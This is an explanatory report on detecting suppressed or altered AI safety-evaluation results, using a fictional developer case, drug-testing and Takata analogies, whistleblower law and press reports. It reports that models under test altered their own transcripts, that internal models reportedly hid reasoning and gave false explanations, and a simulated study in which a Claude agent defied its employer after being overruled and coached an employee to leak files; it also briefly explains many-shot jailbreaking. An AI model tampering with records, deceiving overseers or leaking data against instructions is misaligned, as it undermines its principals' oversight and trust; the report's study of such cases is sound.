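A second approach is to compare the tests a developer reported with those it promised in a safety framework, a public commitment or an earlier card. The outsider needs to read the definitions closely, because a developer can decide that a promise doesn't cover a particular model. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan point out that readers therefore couldn't tell whether the model had crossed any of the company's thresholds.

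### Grading a system card with STREAM

STREAM allows an outsider to grade how fully a developer describes each test. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups.

| Group | Main questions for the developer |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | What danger does the test measure? Which scores would rule it in or out? What does a typical question look like? |
| Construction and grading | How many tasks are there, and in what format? Who wrote the answers, and who or what graded the responses? |
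| Elicitation | Which version of the model did you test, with which safeguards, prompts and tools? |
| Performance | What were the typical or highest scores? How uncertain are they? How many runs did you make? What happened under other conditions? |
| Baselines | How did human experts do, and who were they? If there were none, what is the comparison? |
| Interpretation | What do you conclude, and what result would have changed your mind? How long did staff have to study the results before release? Did anyone disagree? |

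A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. A developer can withhold dangerous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body that vouches for them in the report. The current version covers only chemical and biological tests with a fixed set of tasks, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity.

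Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question from a test, a full account of elicitation, or the specific results that would have changed its conclusions.

Reed and colleagues also showed how much a missing comparison can matter. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own older models, but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. For one of these tests, the experts had taken a harder version. The study covered only three reports, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was improving over time.

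STREAM has a serious limitation for detecting suppression because it grades only the tests that a report includes, so a company loses no credit for leaving out a test with a bad result. It also gives credit for reporting the number of runs behind the published score, and Northmoor could truthfully report one run for the biology test. An outsider should therefore also ask the company how many finished runs of this test it made on the release candidate and what each one scored.

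### Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. It had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish safety evaluations for major new models, and made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024. On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

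Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April. In it, Google said that it published one detailed technical report for each model family, and would publish the 2.5 report after the series became generally available. It would also publish separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

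Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, complained that the card lacked key safety results. He said Google might not have finished its tests, or might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the full release.

Neither explanation establishes what Google's leaders knew in March. If the company had finished its tests, its leaders may have read every result while the public waited for a summary. If it hadn't, some results didn't exist yet, so no one could have hidden them. A public card would have the same gap if staff had concealed a result from the leaders, and only internal records could distinguish these cases. Similarly, an outsider could see that Larch's system card leaves out the cyber test, but couldn't tell from the card whether the memo had left it out too.

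Google published a longer card in late June. The Future of Life Institute table records that the model had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, but not the critical level in Google's framework. An investigator would want to know when Google first had that result. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the AI Security Institute, had checked the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

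Google's practice has since improved, at least for some models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the card for Gemini 3 Pro as last updated on 18 November 2025, the day the model launched, so the card was apparently ready on time. Brundage and colleagues also cite a separate report on that model under Google's safety framework. But the *Model cards* page gives only the date of each card's latest update, so a reader can't tell whether the card for Gemini 4 Argon, dated 13 October 2026, had an earlier version. Outsiders could check whether future cards arrive on time by saving a copy on launch day.

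## Checking whether results or records were altered

So far, Northmoor's auditor has assumed the raw logs are accurate and checked only whether staff reported what was in them. But someone could have changed a score between the log and the memo, or changed the log itself. The table lists five checks for such changes, starting with the easiest.

| Check | What it needs | What a mismatch can show | Innocent causes |
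|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score | Raw log, scoring code, answer key | Someone changed the score or the grades | A bug in the grader; a corrected answer key; rounding |
| Compare drafts | Editing history of the summary and memo | Someone removed or softened a result | New results; shortening; typing errors |
| Compare file times with job times | File records, job log, backups | Someone edited the log after the run | Copied files; automatic regrading; different time zones |
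| Look for late changes to the tasks or grader | History of the task set, answer key and scoring code | Someone changed the rules to move the score | Faults that staff noticed only when they read the answers |
| Rerun the evaluation | Stored checkpoint, tools, settings, computing time | The model is unlikely to have produced the recorded result | Random variation; tools that have changed since |

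### Recomputing the score

The auditor first counts the grades in the log, which takes minutes. She then regrades the model's answers, which takes longer but can reveal more. Suppose someone reclassified five of Larch's 23 solved cyber tasks as failures. If they changed only the summary, the log still contains 23 successes, and she can detect the change by counting them. If they also changed the grades in the log, she counts 18 successes, the same number as in the summary, and has to regrade the 50 answers to find the other five.

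An investigator should regrade the model's answers with the scoring code and answer key that staff originally used, and then with the current versions. If only the old versions reproduce the reported score, staff have probably fixed a bug or corrected an answer since. If neither does, she needs to ask where the reported score came from.

Some tests use another AI model to grade written answers, and that model may pass an answer once and fail it the next time. Before treating a gap of one or two tasks as suspicious, an investigator should grade the whole log several times to see how much the score varies.

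Regrading also depends on the log showing what the model actually did. Models under test have altered parts of their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so a faulty log doesn't necessarily mean that staff tampered with it.

### Comparing drafts and dates

Most word processors and shared folders keep earlier versions of a document. The auditor lists every number that changed between the first draft and the last, with the editor, the time and any reason given. She then checks whether the changes mostly make the model look safer, since corrections of honest mistakes should go in both directions. She also looks for softened wording, such as "exceeded the threshold in one run" becoming "performed close to the threshold", and for deleted details. If an editor only wanted a shorter memo, the cuts would probably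 include some reassuring details as well as worrying ones.

In the evaluation team's shared folder, she finds an analyst's summary of the biology run in which Larch solved 58 of 100 tasks. The summary never reached the decision memo. Its first draft gives the score as 58%. The second draft, saved a day later, gives 54%, with a note that eight tasks were "broken". Her count from the log is also 58. The drafts show her what changed and when, but she doesn't yet know whether the analyst was right to change it.

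File modification times can show whether anyone changed a run's raw log. If the cluster's job log shows that the run ended at 2 a.m. on Tuesday, and the raw log was last modified on Thursday afternoon, a person or a program wrote to the raw log after the run. Comparing it with a backup from Wednesday would show which lines changed.

Without a backup, file dates are weak evidence. Copying a file can reset its date, and anyone with the right permissions can set a false one, so a date that matches the job doesn't prove the file is unaltered. Tamper-evident logs, in which any later edit leaves a trace, would make this check much more reliable.

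### Eight tasks dropped as "broken"

The eight tasks that the analyst dropped were all ones that Larch had solved. Removing them lowers both the number solved and the total:

$$\frac{58}{100} = 58\% \qquad \frac{58-8}{100-8} = \frac{50}{92} \approx 54\%$$

Northmoor orders deeper tests at 55%, so the exclusions moved this run from above the threshold to below it.

Evaluations do contain broken tasks. The hacking test behind the Hugging Face incident unintentionally included some impossible tasks because, as Wijk and colleagues explain, it isn't always easy to tell whether an attacker can exploit a software flaw. But a model fails an impossible task, so removing one raises its score. If the analyst had dropped eight tasks that Larch failed, the result would have been 58 of 92, or 63%.

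A solved task can be broken in other ways. The grader might accept wrong answers, or the question might give the right one away. If the faults had nothing to do with whether Larch solved a task, however, the chance that all eight broken tasks would be among the 58 it solved is:

$$\frac{58}{100} \times \frac{57}{99} \times \cdots \times \frac{51}{93} \approx 0.01$$

The auditor can't treat this 1% as the probability that the analyst was honest, because someone searching for answers that had wrongly received credit would look only at solved tasks and so drop only solved tasks. But the figure does give her a reason to ask how the analyst chose which tasks to inspect. She should also notice that if even one of the eight had been a task that Larch failed, the score would have stayed above the threshold, at 51 of 92, or 55.4%.

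Next she checks when staff first knew about the faults. If an engineer had reported the eight tasks before the run, the score couldn't have influenced the decision to call them broken. The earliest mention is the analyst's note, written a day after the run, when the score was known. That timing doesn't show wrongdoing by itself, since people often notice a bad question only when they see strange answers to it.

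A task that is broken in one run is broken in every run on the same version of the test, so she excludes the eight tasks from the other two runs as well. Even if Larch had solved all eight in the run that scored 61%, it would still have 53 of 92, or 58%. The decision memo reports 49 of 100 for the remaining run, so whoever wrote it was still counting the eight tasks, perhaps because nobody had told them about the analyst's note.

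She can examine a change to the grader in the same way. Suppose staff had decided after the run that an answer must state an exact temperature to count as correct. The rule might be sensible, but it should apply to all three runs and to any earlier model whose score the memo compares with Larch's. If staff applied it only to one inconvenient run, the old and new scores aren't comparable.

### Judging the exclusions without seeing the scores

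The auditor still has to find out whether the eight tasks were broken. A reviewer who knows that dropping them lowers the score may be influenced by that knowledge, so she hides it:

1. She writes down what counts as broken, such as a wrong answer key, a question with two defensible answers or a tool that doesn't work.
2. She recruits biologists who didn't work on Larch and whom Northmoor allows to see the questions.
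3. She gives them all 100 tasks in random order, with the answer key and grading rules, but without Larch's answers, the scores or the analyst's list.
4. Two reviewers judge each task separately, and a third settles disagreements.
5. She compares their verdicts with the analyst's list and recomputes the score.

| What the reviewers find | Corrected score | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Only the eight dropped tasks are broken | 50 of 92, or 54% | The analyst's exclusions were sound |
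| No task is broken | 58 of 100, or 58% | The analyst was wrong, honestly or otherwise |
| The eight are broken, and so are eight that Larch failed | 50 of 84, or 60% | The analyst looked for faults only among solved tasks |

The last result is the easiest to miss because the score was misleading even though every exclusion was correct. An analyst can make this mistake in good faith, since people are more likely to search for errors when a score is alarming than when it is reassuring. The reviewers therefore need to judge the whole test. If there isn't time, the auditor can mix the eight tasks with a random sample of the other 92.

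Reviewers who see only the questions will miss some faults, such as the model finding the answer key in a file that staff left on the test machine. They can look for these faults in a second round by reading the model's answers with the grades removed.

### Rerunning the evaluation

A rerun takes more resources than any other check, because it needs computing time, staff and the original setup. The legal hold should have preserved checkpoint 7 and its tools, but a website the model used may have changed, or a program may behave differently after an update. The auditor can test the setup first by rerunning an evaluation whose result nobody disputes. If the new score is very different from the original, she should fix the setup before drawing conclusions about the biology test.

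Even in a perfect copy of the original conditions, the score will vary by chance. One run's standard deviation is about five points, so for the difference between two independent runs it is:

$$\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.07$$

Two runs with unaltered results would therefore differ by 14 points or more about one time in 20. She couldn't tell from a rerun whether 58% or 54% was the right score for the first run. But a rerun could expose a much larger falsification. If staff had reported 30% and the rerun gave 57%, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

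She can learn more by comparing individual tasks. If the log records a failure on a task that Larch solves in all ten reruns, she should read the original answer to see whether someone changed the grade.

### How drug inspectors find altered tests

Drug manufacturers test each batch before they sell it, and a failed batch costs them money, so their laboratories have similar reasons to hide bad results. The FDA's guidance on current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) records, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), explains how the agency expects manufacturers to keep them. The guidance isn't binding, but it interprets binding regulations, including one that requires laboratories to keep complete data from all tests.

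The main tool is the audit trail, a secure, time-stamped record that a computer makes automatically whenever someone creates, changes or deletes data. Much of the guidance concerns chromatography, in which an instrument separates a sample into its components and draws each one as a peak. A chemist can later make the peaks look larger or smaller by adjusting the baseline. The FDA therefore requires the laboratory to keep every reprocessed result, and expects the audit trail to identify who ran the test, when, and with what settings. An AI developer that regraded a log three times and kept only the last score would not meet this standard.

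Inspectors also look for unofficial tests. Before testing a batch, a laboratory checks its instrument by injecting a standard solution. A technician who injects some of the real batch instead can learn whether it will pass before the official test. The FDA treats this as a way to disguise "testing into compliance", which means testing repeatedly until a sample passes. A laboratory that checks its instrument with a real sample has to take it from a different batch. Similarly, an AI developer could check its evaluation software with an older model, so that a software check on the release candidate would stand out.

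Someone can also repeat an AI evaluation until the model scores below the threshold. If the model has a 13% chance of doing so in each run, this would take about eight runs on average, and the person could then report a genuine result.

Laboratories must also record, investigate and justify any injections they abort. A company may invalidate a result only with a documented scientific reason, and the quality unit, which decides whether to release the batch, still receives the original data along with the explanation. Under a similar rule, Northmoor's decision-makers would have received both the 58% and the 54% figures and could have judged the eight exclusions themselves.

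The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) reports that since 2014 a growing number of FDA warning letters had cited data integrity problems, including disabled audit trails, discarded results, unreported failures, and records signed by people who hadn't done the review. An AI auditor should likewise check that logging was on throughout the test period and find out who could have switched it off. The FDA wants that power to belong to someone who isn't responsible for the results. It also objects to shared logins because nobody can tell who made a change.

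FDA inspectors, unlike hired auditors, have a legal right to inspect and copy required records, including any email that authorises the release of a batch.

### Takata's airbag inflators

The Japanese company Takata, once the world's second-largest airbag supplier, falsified safety tests for about 15 years. It pleaded guilty to wire fraud in February 2017, and the court imposed $1 billion in penalties, mostly restitution, according to the Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*.

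An airbag inflator burns propellant to produce gas, and if the pressure rises too far, it can explode and throw metal at the people in the car. Carmakers set limits for pressure and toxic gas, and Takata sent them its inflator test results. In the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, the company admitted that it had fabricated, removed or altered data in its reports to carmakers. Three executives commonly called this "XX-ing" the data. After inflators began rupturing in cars around 2008, the executives kept withholding test results from carmakers, including some from tests in which inflators had ruptured.

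Takata also edited test data in subtler ways. Honda and Takata jointly hired Brian O'Neill, a former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, to audit the tests. IndustryWeek's *Honda Audit Finds Takata Engineers Manipulated Air-Bag Test Data* (2016) reports that he found results missing "not because they were bad results, but because the results that remained were better". Removing them made the inflators look more consistent than they were. O'Neill had both the original version of a report and the shorter, "prettier" version that Takata had sent to Honda.

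Takata's American engineers had made similar comparisons years earlier. In November 2000 they wrote an internal report on discrepancies in results Takata had sent to Honda, including ruptures reported as normal deployments, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Takata emails show brash exchanges about data tampering* (2016). In 2005 an engineer, Bob Schubert, sent a vice president a memo detailing eight changes to original test reports. Minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, who obtained the memo, also found a 2010 presentation that compared the real data for an experimental inflator with the figures Honda had received. Takata told the committee that the inflator never went into production, and it denied any link between the altered data and the defects behind its recalls.

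Schubert's later emails are harder to interpret. In 2006 he wrote to a colleague that plotting all the results together had helped disguise that they fell into two distinct groups. He also suggested changing colours "to divert attention". Takata said Schubert was discussing the format of a presentation. Recomputing the results wouldn't have settled the matter, since by Schubert's own account the plot included every data point.

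The carmakers had only the finished reports. The falsification from 2000 became public in 2015 through a lawsuit for Patricia Mincey, a Florida driver paralysed in a 2014 crash. That November, after reviewing millions of Takata's internal documents, Honda announced that Takata had misrepresented and manipulated test data. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Tanaka et al. (Takata Corporation)*, senior executives had known of the fraud for years, but Takata disciplined nobody until 2015.

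Prosecutors also charged three executives. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2016) alleges that one told a junior engineer to remove ruptures from a report, and that another later signed an internal comparison stating that the report contained "data that does not exist". The department still listed the case as pending in September 2023.

Northmoor's auditor should search for documents like the engineers' 2000 report and Schubert's memo, in which staff compared original results with reported ones. An employee who objected to a change may already have recorded exactly what was changed.

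## What insiders can establish

Northmoor's auditor now has the analyst's two drafts, the logs of the unregistered biology runs and a decision memo that leaves out the cyber test. These show what happened to the scores, but not why. For example, the analyst described eight tasks as "broken" in a note but didn't record whether a manager had asked for a lower score. The auditor has to talk to the staff to find out.

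People can also tell her about events that left no record. An engineer who questioned Larch by hand from a laptop knows the test took place. Whoever ended a run early knows whether a tool had failed or the score looked bad. A distribution list shows who received a summary, but not who read it, and a manager who never received the summary may have heard a score over lunch. An instruction to leave out a result is also easier to give aloud than in writing.

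### Interviewing the staff

Memories of exact scores and dates are poor, so the auditor asks mainly for reasons, names and leads, and then returns to the records. She could work in this order:

1. She interviews the engineers who ran the tests and the staff who look after the shared computers. She then sees the analyst, the memo's writer, the managers and finally the chief executive. Managers often know a result only from a summary, so if she spoke only to them she might hear the memo again.
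2. She sees each person alone, with as little time as possible between interviews. If Northmoor's lawyer attends, the lawyer should explain that they represent the company and not the employee.
3. She begins with open questions. Which tests of Larch did you run or hear about? Did anyone stop, repeat or leave out a test? Which result worried you most, and whom did you tell?
4. For each answer, she asks how the person knows. If they heard it from a colleague, she interviews the colleague.
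5. She then shows them the documents and asks them to explain any differences.
6. She writes up her notes the same day, lets the person correct them and keeps both versions.

If she opened with the two drafts, the analyst could fit his explanation to them and would learn what she had and hadn't found. Questions about the 58% run also wouldn't prompt anyone to mention a test she didn't know about. But she eventually has to show him the documents, because an innocent analyst needs the chance to explain them.

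Suppose the engineer who ran the biology test says he told the team leader about the 61% score at a Thursday meeting. He knows first-hand what he said, but a colleague who wasn't there and says that "everyone knew" is repeating what others told her. The calendar can confirm the meeting and who was invited, but the auditor needs another attendee to confirm the conversation. Small differences between their accounts are normal, and accounts that match word for word may be rehearsed.

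### What a signed statement is worth

Before she finishes, the auditor asks staff to sign a statement that they have disclosed all material evaluations of Larch. Someone who hid the cyber score could sign it and claim to have thought the score wasn't material. To prevent this, she can add that the signer has disclosed every test of any version of Larch that they ran, ordered, stopped or knew about, including unfinished and repeated runs.

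Each person can sign only for what they know. If nobody told the chief executive that Larch had solved 23 of 50 cyber tasks, he could honestly sign a false statement. The engineers' signatures are therefore worth at least as much as his.

Financial auditors collect similar statements from a company's management. Under the PCAOB's standard AS 2805, these statements count as evidence but don't replace the rest of the audit. If a manager refuses to sign, the auditor normally can't give a clean opinion.

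Auditors can ask engineers to sign a statement that the list of tests is complete, including any that were stopped. A signature can't prove this, because anyone willing to hide a test would probably be willing to sign. But if a hidden test is discovered later, someone who ran it and signed can't easily claim that nobody asked about it. Being asked to sign may also prompt an honest but nervous engineer to speak up. If an engineer crosses out the word "stopped", the auditor has a reason to look for stopped tests.

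### Who the law protects

California protects some whistleblowers from retaliation, depending on who they are, what they report and whom they tell. Any employee covered by Californian employment law may report a suspected breach of the law, including SB 53, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An engineer at Northmoor could therefore report that Larch's system card was misleading, or that staff had broken the company's safety framework by withholding a score from its leaders.

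SB 53 gives an additional right to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI thinks most safety staff probably qualify, but the definition is vague and a court may have to settle it.

Under SB 53, a covered employee may go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or outside auditors, so Northmoor's auditor shouldn't promise witnesses that the law protects what they tell her. She can ask the board to instruct staff in writing to cooperate and to forbid retaliation, and she can remind witnesses of the official channels.

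One of those channels is inside the company. Large frontier developers must let covered employees report anonymously and update them monthly on the investigation. Officers and directors must receive the reports and the company's responses at least quarterly, though Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes an exception for any officer or director accused in the report. Employers must also give staff written notice of their rights each year, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

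An auditor should ask for this channel's records, because an earlier complaint about Larch would show what the directors knew and when. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, found that most of the people in its six named cases had first complained internally. The sample is small, and AIWI used public information without contacting the companies.

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 have gaps. Lawmakers removed contractors from them, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. LawAI points out that AI companies often hire contractors to evaluate models or attack them to find weaknesses, so the person who ran a test may have no protection. Employees can use the anonymous channel if they report in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

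The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is trivial for a large frontier developer. A lawsuit is a greater threat because an employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees, and the law shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, (EU) 2019/1937, protects more people, including contractors, former staff, job applicants, and relatives who might face retaliation at work. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the Act, and the Commission says that protection begins on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online channel that accepts anonymous reports and lets the office send follow-up questions. The directive also protects public disclosures in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. An engineer in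 San Francisco could use the AI Office's channel but might not be able to enforce European rights against a Californian employer.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports of serious dangers even if no law had been broken. The bill has no effect unless it becomes law, and it lapses if Congress hasn't passed it by the time the session ends in early January 2027. Witnesses should check its status with a lawyer before relying on it.

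### Confidentiality agreements

An agreement can keep a witness silent even if a court would never enforce it. According to the Portland Press Herald, OpenAI whistleblowers said in July 2024 that they had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the company's severance, nondisclosure and employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements illegally threatened to penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators.

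Altman said that in May 2024 OpenAI had voided its non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel former employees' vested shares, and that it had never used that right. OpenAI also said that its policy protected reports to any government agency. Grassley asked for the agreements as proof, but OpenAI hadn't supplied them when he wrote to Altman that August. Even a clause that a company never uses can deter employees from speaking, because they can't know that the company won't use it.

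SB 53 now forbids any rule, policy or contract that prevents a protected disclosure, according to The National Law Review. Other conversations, including an interview with an outside auditor, may still breach an agreement. Northmoor's auditor should therefore read the company's standard agreements and ask for a written release that frees current staff, former staff and contractors to talk to her.

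The auditor can ask witnesses not to compare accounts with colleagues, but she should state in writing that they remain free to go to the authorities. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 because it made witnesses in its internal investigations sign a statement threatening discipline if they discussed their interviews without the legal department's approval.

### The week of tests on GPT-4o

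In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. The article, reprinted by the Sun Journal, relied on three unnamed people "familiar with the matter" and an unnamed representative of OpenAI's Preparedness team.

The representative is probably the best witness, because he took part in the preparations and had no obvious reason to make OpenAI look bad. He confirmed that the tests took one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said the week was enough to complete them. He also said that in April he and company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the new tests found anything alarming.

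It is harder to tell what the three other people knew first-hand. One said "We basically failed at the process", which suggests involvement, but the article doesn't say whether any of them ran a test. The same person said OpenAI planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The article also quotes William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who had noticed a pattern of rushed safety work. He resigned in February, so he couldn't have seen the tests that spring.

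An investigator could check most of this from records. The job log would show how long each test ran, and notes of the April meeting would confirm the fallback plan. The date on the party invitation would show whether it was sent before the results came in. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received a scorecard of risks, and the time the scorecard arrived would show how long the group had to study it.

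An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. The company later told a group of senators it had consulted more than 100 outside experts about the model's risks, according to the Portland Press Herald.

The account is evidence of rushed testing but not of suppression. The witnesses agree that the testing was hurried, though they differ on whether it was adequate. None of them claimed that anyone hid a bad test result, and staff had expected the model to pass. The Preparedness team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time, so the group knew about the rush.

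Lawsuits have since repeated the claim. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 and alleged that it had compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. They still have to prove this, and any part of a complaint that relies on the 2024 article doesn't independently corroborate it. Sworn testimony from the testers, or the original test schedule, would be new evidence.

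### The November 2026 Axios report

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Axios named none of the employees, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes. The number of sources makes it likely that the debates are real. But the sources may not have run any tests themselves, and several may have heard about the same result from one colleague.

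| Claim | How the sources know | Record that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models were difficult or impossible to control in tests | Unclear; the report gives no test, date or score | Raw logs and incident reports from those tests |
| The most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave false explanations | Partly second-hand; sources relayed what researchers had found | Transcripts, compared with logs of what the models did |
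| Models smarter than people will be able to trick them | One researcher's prediction | None yet |
| Executives are out of touch with the risks | Several employees' opinion | Memos and minutes showing what executives read and how they responded |
| Executives will choose profits over safety | Employees' fear about future decisions | Any release that goes ahead over a recorded objection |

None of these claims is about a company hiding a test result. If staff and executives are arguing over whether to release a model, at least some of the worrying results must have reached the people in charge. To find out whether all of them did, an auditor could ask the sources which test they meant, who ran it and who received the score.

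The companies' replies are consistent with the general concern. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and said it had delayed a recent model's early training to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) adds that in an 18 November publication OpenAI described holding models back. It also reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This pause could explain a gap in test records from those days.

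Casar, the congressman who had questioned Anthropic about its review of cyber tests, responded that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. A congressional committee could ask them under oath which events they saw themselves and which they heard about from others. Until then, the report mainly helps investigators decide which logs to request.

### A Claude model in a simulated cover-up

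AI assistants can now read a company's messages and files, so one might come across conflicting test results before a person does. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a study of how AI agents misbehave. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, the assistant to a fictional safety team at Anthropic. Its instructions included "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Another AI model played all the human colleagues from a detailed script.

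In the story, Anthropic is about to announce that a fictional model, Claude 5, resists many-shot jailbreaking. This attack fills a prompt with examples of an AI answering harmful requests, so that the model will answer the next one. According to the announcement, Claude 5 resists the attack with 150 examples in the prompt. Atlas finds an older folder showing that the same model failed at 15 examples under the standard method.

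Atlas first raised the conflict with the evaluations lead and refused a request to move the older results into a personal archive. It then went to the team lead and to the company's leadership, who replied that they had reviewed the files and were confident in the result. Atlas accepted this. In the script, Claude 5 then launched, the evaluations lead resigned and the folder disappeared.

Atlas tried to email an outside audit team, but the system blocked the message. Atlas then gave a junior researcher, Jenny, a link to the evidence, described ways to get it out of the company and helped her word a question for a channel that other AI companies could read. Jenny posted the question. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) found from the transcripts that the leader Atlas defied was a fictional Dario Amodei. The researchers' 14,000-word post does not mention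 this.

Lynch and colleagues consider the early complaints reasonable but object to what Atlas did after its employer told it to stop. They ran the scenario 20 times on each of 13 models. A model itself sent confidential information outside without permission in only nine of the 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so three times and Opus 4.5 never did. These figures don't count coaching a person to leak, because the researchers had no reliable automatic way to score it.

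The simulation provides almost no evidence about real inquiries. The researchers invented the conflicting results and the disappearing folder, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how often companies hide tests. No human employee had to decide whether to risk a job. The researchers also revised the scenario repeatedly while looking for interesting failures. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that such scenarios can be set up to produce a particular outcome.

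Jenny read the files herself, but Atlas had chosen which ones to show her and told her what they meant. If Northmoor's staff used a similar assistant, the auditor should ask each witness whether they found a document themselves or the assistant pointed them to it. The auditor should then read the assistant's messages and look for files it left out.

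## Telling ordinary archiving from suppression

When Northmoor's auditor asks why two biology runs on Larch never reached the register or the decision memo, someone will probably give her a reason, perhaps that the software was faulty or that the test answers had leaked. The reason may well be true, since developers routinely retire tests and archive records (store or retire them under a rule that doesn't depend on whether the results were welcome). But a false reason can sound just as plausible, so she has to look for the records a true one would have left.

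### Good reasons to shelve a test

| Reason | Record that should exist | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A newer checkpoint replaced the one in the test | The newer checkpoint, and a run of the same test on it | Nobody repeated the test |
| The software was broken | A bug report, the corrected code and a new run | Staff kept other runs that had the same bug |
| The answers had leaked | Transcripts or training data containing the answers; new questions | Staff can't show where the answers leaked |
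| The test was too easy to be informative | Near-perfect scores from several models; a harder test | The scores still had plenty of room to rise |
| The content was hazardous | A written decision to restrict access, and a list of who kept it | The score disappeared along with the dangerous details |
| A scheduled deletion removed the log | A schedule older than the run; a list of everything the program deleted that day | A person deleted the file by hand, or early |

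Some of these reasons justify retiring a test but not withholding its last result. Once models answer nearly every question on a test of dangerous knowledge correctly, the test can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous. Staff may sensibly stop using it, but the final score is bad news and belongs in the decision memo. Hazardous content in a test doesn't justify withholding its score either.

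Leaked answers and broken software can make a score meaningless. The developer then doesn't know how capable the model is and has no evidence that it is safe. If staff throw out an alarming score and never run a corrected test, the memo should mention that a valid result is missing.

A small team may fix a bug in ten minutes without filing a report, so missing paperwork isn't always suspicious. The auditor should compare the shelved test with others that the same team retired. If the team wrote a report for nearly every broken test except the one with the alarming score, the missing report is stronger evidence of suppression than it would be at a company that never writes them.

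### Questions that separate the two

1. **Did the rule predate the result?** A rule that staff wrote before the run can't have been a response to its score. A later rule needs more explanation.
2. **Did anyone write down the reason at the time?** People can invent a reason months later, when they know what an investigator is looking for. The auditor should check the date in the editing history, because anyone can type an earlier date at the top of a memo.
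3. **Who decided?** An engineer who looks after the test software has less to gain from shelving a bad result than a manager who has promised a launch date. She should also ask whether a second person approved the decision and whether that person saw the score.
4. **Did a better test replace it?** Staff who believe a test is faulty usually still want to know the answer, so they repair it or find another. A replacement that is easier for the model to pass doesn't count.
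5. **Can anyone still retrieve the record?** Archived files have a location and an owner. Someone who expects to defend a decision has a reason to keep the evidence.
6. **Did staff treat welcome results alike?** If a bug is serious enough to void an alarming run, it should also void a reassuring run with the same bug.

A careful person who wanted to bury a result could satisfy several of these by writing a plausible reason on the day and putting the log in the official archive. Equal treatment is probably the hardest to fake, because it depends on how staff handled many other tests, often before anyone had a motive to hide this result.

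### The two biology runs under different facts

Larch solved 58 and 61 of 100 tasks in the two unregistered runs, and 49 in the third run, which the memo reported. The scores alone are not enough to determine whether someone suppressed the higher two. Northmoor and both versions of events below are invented.

In the innocent version, the analyst noticed in transcripts of the first run that Larch had copied the answers to eight tasks from a file. An engineer discovered that staff had left the file on the test machine. It held the answers to 30 of the tasks, and Larch could also have read it during the second run. The logs had shown identical settings for all three runs because the settings didn't list the files on the machine. Northmoor's testing guide already voided any run in which the model could read the answers. The engineer removed the file and ran the test again.

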